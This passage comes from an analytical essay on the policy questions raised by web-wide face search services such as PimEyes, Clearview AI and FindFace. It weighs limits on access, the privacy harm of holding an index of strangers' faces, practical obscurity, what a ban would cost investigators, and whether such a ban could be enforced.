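When a company closes face search to the public but not to the state, the state can still use it to track people, as happened in Russia. NtechLab closed FindFace to private users in 2018 to concentrate on products for governments and companies, according to The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology*. By 2021, the authorities were using the software to track opposition activists and journalists through Moscow's network of more than 189,000 cameras.

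Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To 'Identify' ICE Officers* strongly criticizes ICE but opposes Skinner's project. It argues that doubtful identifications will hurt innocent people and encourage laws that let only the government use the technology. It also questions why police may use a method that legislators find so alarming when activists use it. Portland took nearly the opposite position to Blackburn's in 2020, when it barred the police and many private organizations, but not individuals, from using face recognition.

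Another option is to give access to vetted journalists and researchers, but someone has to choose them. If the search company does, its commercial interests may influence the choice. Clearview AI sells to police, government agencies and public defenders but not to the public, according to GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*. It is sensible to include public defenders, who can check a match that police used against their client. But Clearview also has a contract with US Customs and Border Protection, for example, which might not want its supplier to help reporters identify border agents.

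Governments have an even clearer conflict of interest. Hong Kong police arrested a protester, Colin Cheung, after he posted a video about his tool for identifying officers. In France, the artist Paolo Cirio took down photos of 4,000 police faces after the interior minister threatened legal action. A hostile government that controlled licenses could deny them to critics, revoke one during an investigation, and learn from the applications whom reporters were looking into, all while its own police searched freely.

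An independent body would be safer, especially if applicants could appeal its decisions and it kept no record of whom they searched for. It would still struggle to decide whether to approve volunteers with no employer or published work. Even if it chose applicants well, the search company would need everyone's face in the index.

### The index as the harm

Privacy groups consider building the index a harm in itself, whoever gets to search it. Max Schrems, chairman of noyb, objects that PimEyes has collected biometric data from billions of images of "innocent people without their knowledge". The Chaos Computer Club, quoted by Koever, calls the result an infrastructure that invites abuse. The campaign group Big Brother Watch warns that it "threatens to end anonymity as we know it".

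The strongest practical reason to worry about an unused index is that its next owner may use it. PimEyes has already changed hands several times. Its owner, Gobronidze, says he cut its use from 60% of its technical capacity to 40% and will never search the dark web, though it could. A buyer could reverse both decisions without collecting any new photos.

Someone could also steal the index, and people can't easily change their faces as they would a leaked password. If PimEyes stored 128 numbers for each of 10 billion faces, at four bytes per number, the codes would take up about five terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive with room for the web addresses. The ClarityCheck leak that Arntz reported shows that a company in this business can leave its files exposed.

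Gobronidze answers the consent argument with a question: "Should everyone be asked if they can be googled every day?" But a face search also finds pages that never named the person, which a name search mostly misses. In Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025), he also denied that PimEyes uses biometric data, saying that it compares general features such as shapes, color and contrast, and said he wouldn't support processing biometric data "indiscriminately". His description of the matching is hard to believe, since PimEyes matched a 17-year-old snapshot with a recent video when the two had only the man's face in common.

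POGO, a US watchdog group, wants strict limits on face search but suggests a possible exception for people looking for their own images in revenge porn, because they consent to the search. But the company must index everyone else's face before it can find theirs. A service could avoid keeping such an index by checking new web pages only for people who had signed up, then discarding the other faces. It would find old images much more slowly, but it wouldn't hold a database of strangers' faces that could be sold or stolen.

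### Practical obscurity

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog argue for a ban based on obscurity, the idea that information is fairly safe when it is "hard to obtain or understand". Northeastern University's *Introduction to Identification Technologies* explains that people have some privacy even on a public street because identifying a passerby usually takes more effort than it is worth. Almost nobody will spend 20 hours naming a stranger from a photo out of curiosity, but many people will do it if it takes a minute and 50 cents.

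The loss of obscurity explains why a correct match can do harm even when it leads only to public pages.

Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that rules milder than a ban won't protect obscurity, because the technology removes the effort of identifying people that used to protect them, harmless uses get them accustomed to it, and US law gives obscurity little protection. Selinger and Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* that consent rules don't solve the problem either, because people can't see the risks they are accepting and no individual can sign away society's interest in obscurity.

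The weakest part of this argument is the claim that harmless uses of face recognition should be banned because they lead people to accept worse ones. Unlocking a phone with your face only checks whether you are its owner and makes no stranger easier to find, so the case for banning it depends on that prediction. There is some evidence on each side. Facebook abandoned its system for naming people in photos in 2021, but its parent company has since brought face recognition back for other purposes. The case for banning indexes of strangers' faces is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the same prediction.

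Obscurity also protects people who have done wrong. In 2025 a British court convicted Richard Burrows, a child abuser who had been in hiding for more than 27 years. According to Biometric Update, detectives had uploaded his mugshot to PimEyes and found a photo of him celebrating his retirement in Thailand.

### What a ban would cost investigators

A ban on web-wide indexes would most harm investigations that start with only an unidentified face. Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat told VICE that he and his colleagues had used PimEyes, along with other methods, to help identify a man who beat people with a baton at a Portland protest. He said PimEyes was pretty much the only option for researchers without access to police tools.

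Much of the other work described earlier could continue. The Sedition Hunters' own tools searched footage of one riot, and most of the Epstein Photo Network's matches came from comparing the files with known people. Investigators can also identify police without face recognition. OpenOversight, a website where people match photos of officers to names or badge numbers, helped journalists in Chicago identify officers who had hit protesters with batons. Matching photos this way takes longer, though, and doesn't work if nobody recognizes the officer.

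Fiorella was glad that PimEyes existed "as a researcher", but worried "as a private individual" that it made stalking easier. In an ideal world, he said, the technology "wouldn't exist at all". These views are consistent because someone can prefer that nobody has face search, but still want researchers to have it if stalkers and police have it anyway. Cirio, who collected the French officers' faces, also believes face recognition should be banned.

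How well a ban would work matters a great deal, because one that stopped researchers but not stalkers from using face search would leave someone with Fiorella's preferences worse off.

### Is control futile?

Gobronidze said that if PimEyes disappeared, "there will still be copies out there". A developer known as Patr10tic told The Washington Post that a ban would be "impossible to enforce" because anyone can combine free software with a program that collects pictures from the web. After the Capitol riot, he extracted faces from more than 40,000 videos on the social network Parler.

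Howell built his tool for recognizing Portland's police with a free Google product and said he wasn't inventing anything new. "The big problem here is getting quality images," he told The New York Times. After gathering thousands of pictures, he could recognize only about 20% of the city's police.

Patr10tic's comparison of face search tools to the Manhattan Project is poor evidence that control is futile, because governments still limit who gets uranium and plutonium decades after the basic physics became public. Photos of faces are far easier to collect, but a useful index needs a very large number of them and constant upkeep.

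PimEyes' own figures give a rough idea of the work needed to maintain a face search index. In 2020 it said it processed one terabyte of images a day from 150 million websites, which a good office internet connection could carry. It now advertises more than 50 million index updates a day. At that rate, going through 10 billion images once would take 200 days. PimEyes had 12 staff in 2025. In 2022 its roughly 150 customers on the most expensive plan would have brought in about €55,000 a month. So a small company can maintain such an index, but a lone stalker probably can't. The company needs servers, staff and paying customers, and a ban can target all of these, even if it can't remove the software from people's computers.

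The best evidence that a ban would be futile comes from Russia. FindFace went offline in September 2018, and Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019) described a successor five months later. But both services concentrated on one social network, VKontakte, so the successor didn't have to cover the whole web. A ban would probably do little to stop small indexes like these, or one built from photos of a particular protest movement.

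A ban could restore some obscurity without stopping every search, because obscurity only ever made people hard to identify. If naming a stranger once again took days of work or a contact in a criminal market, determined people would still do it, but most curious or angry people wouldn't.

Face search may be easier to control than the number of rival services suggests, because some of them have no index of their own. Shutting down one index could disable several services at once, though outsiders can't tell how many.
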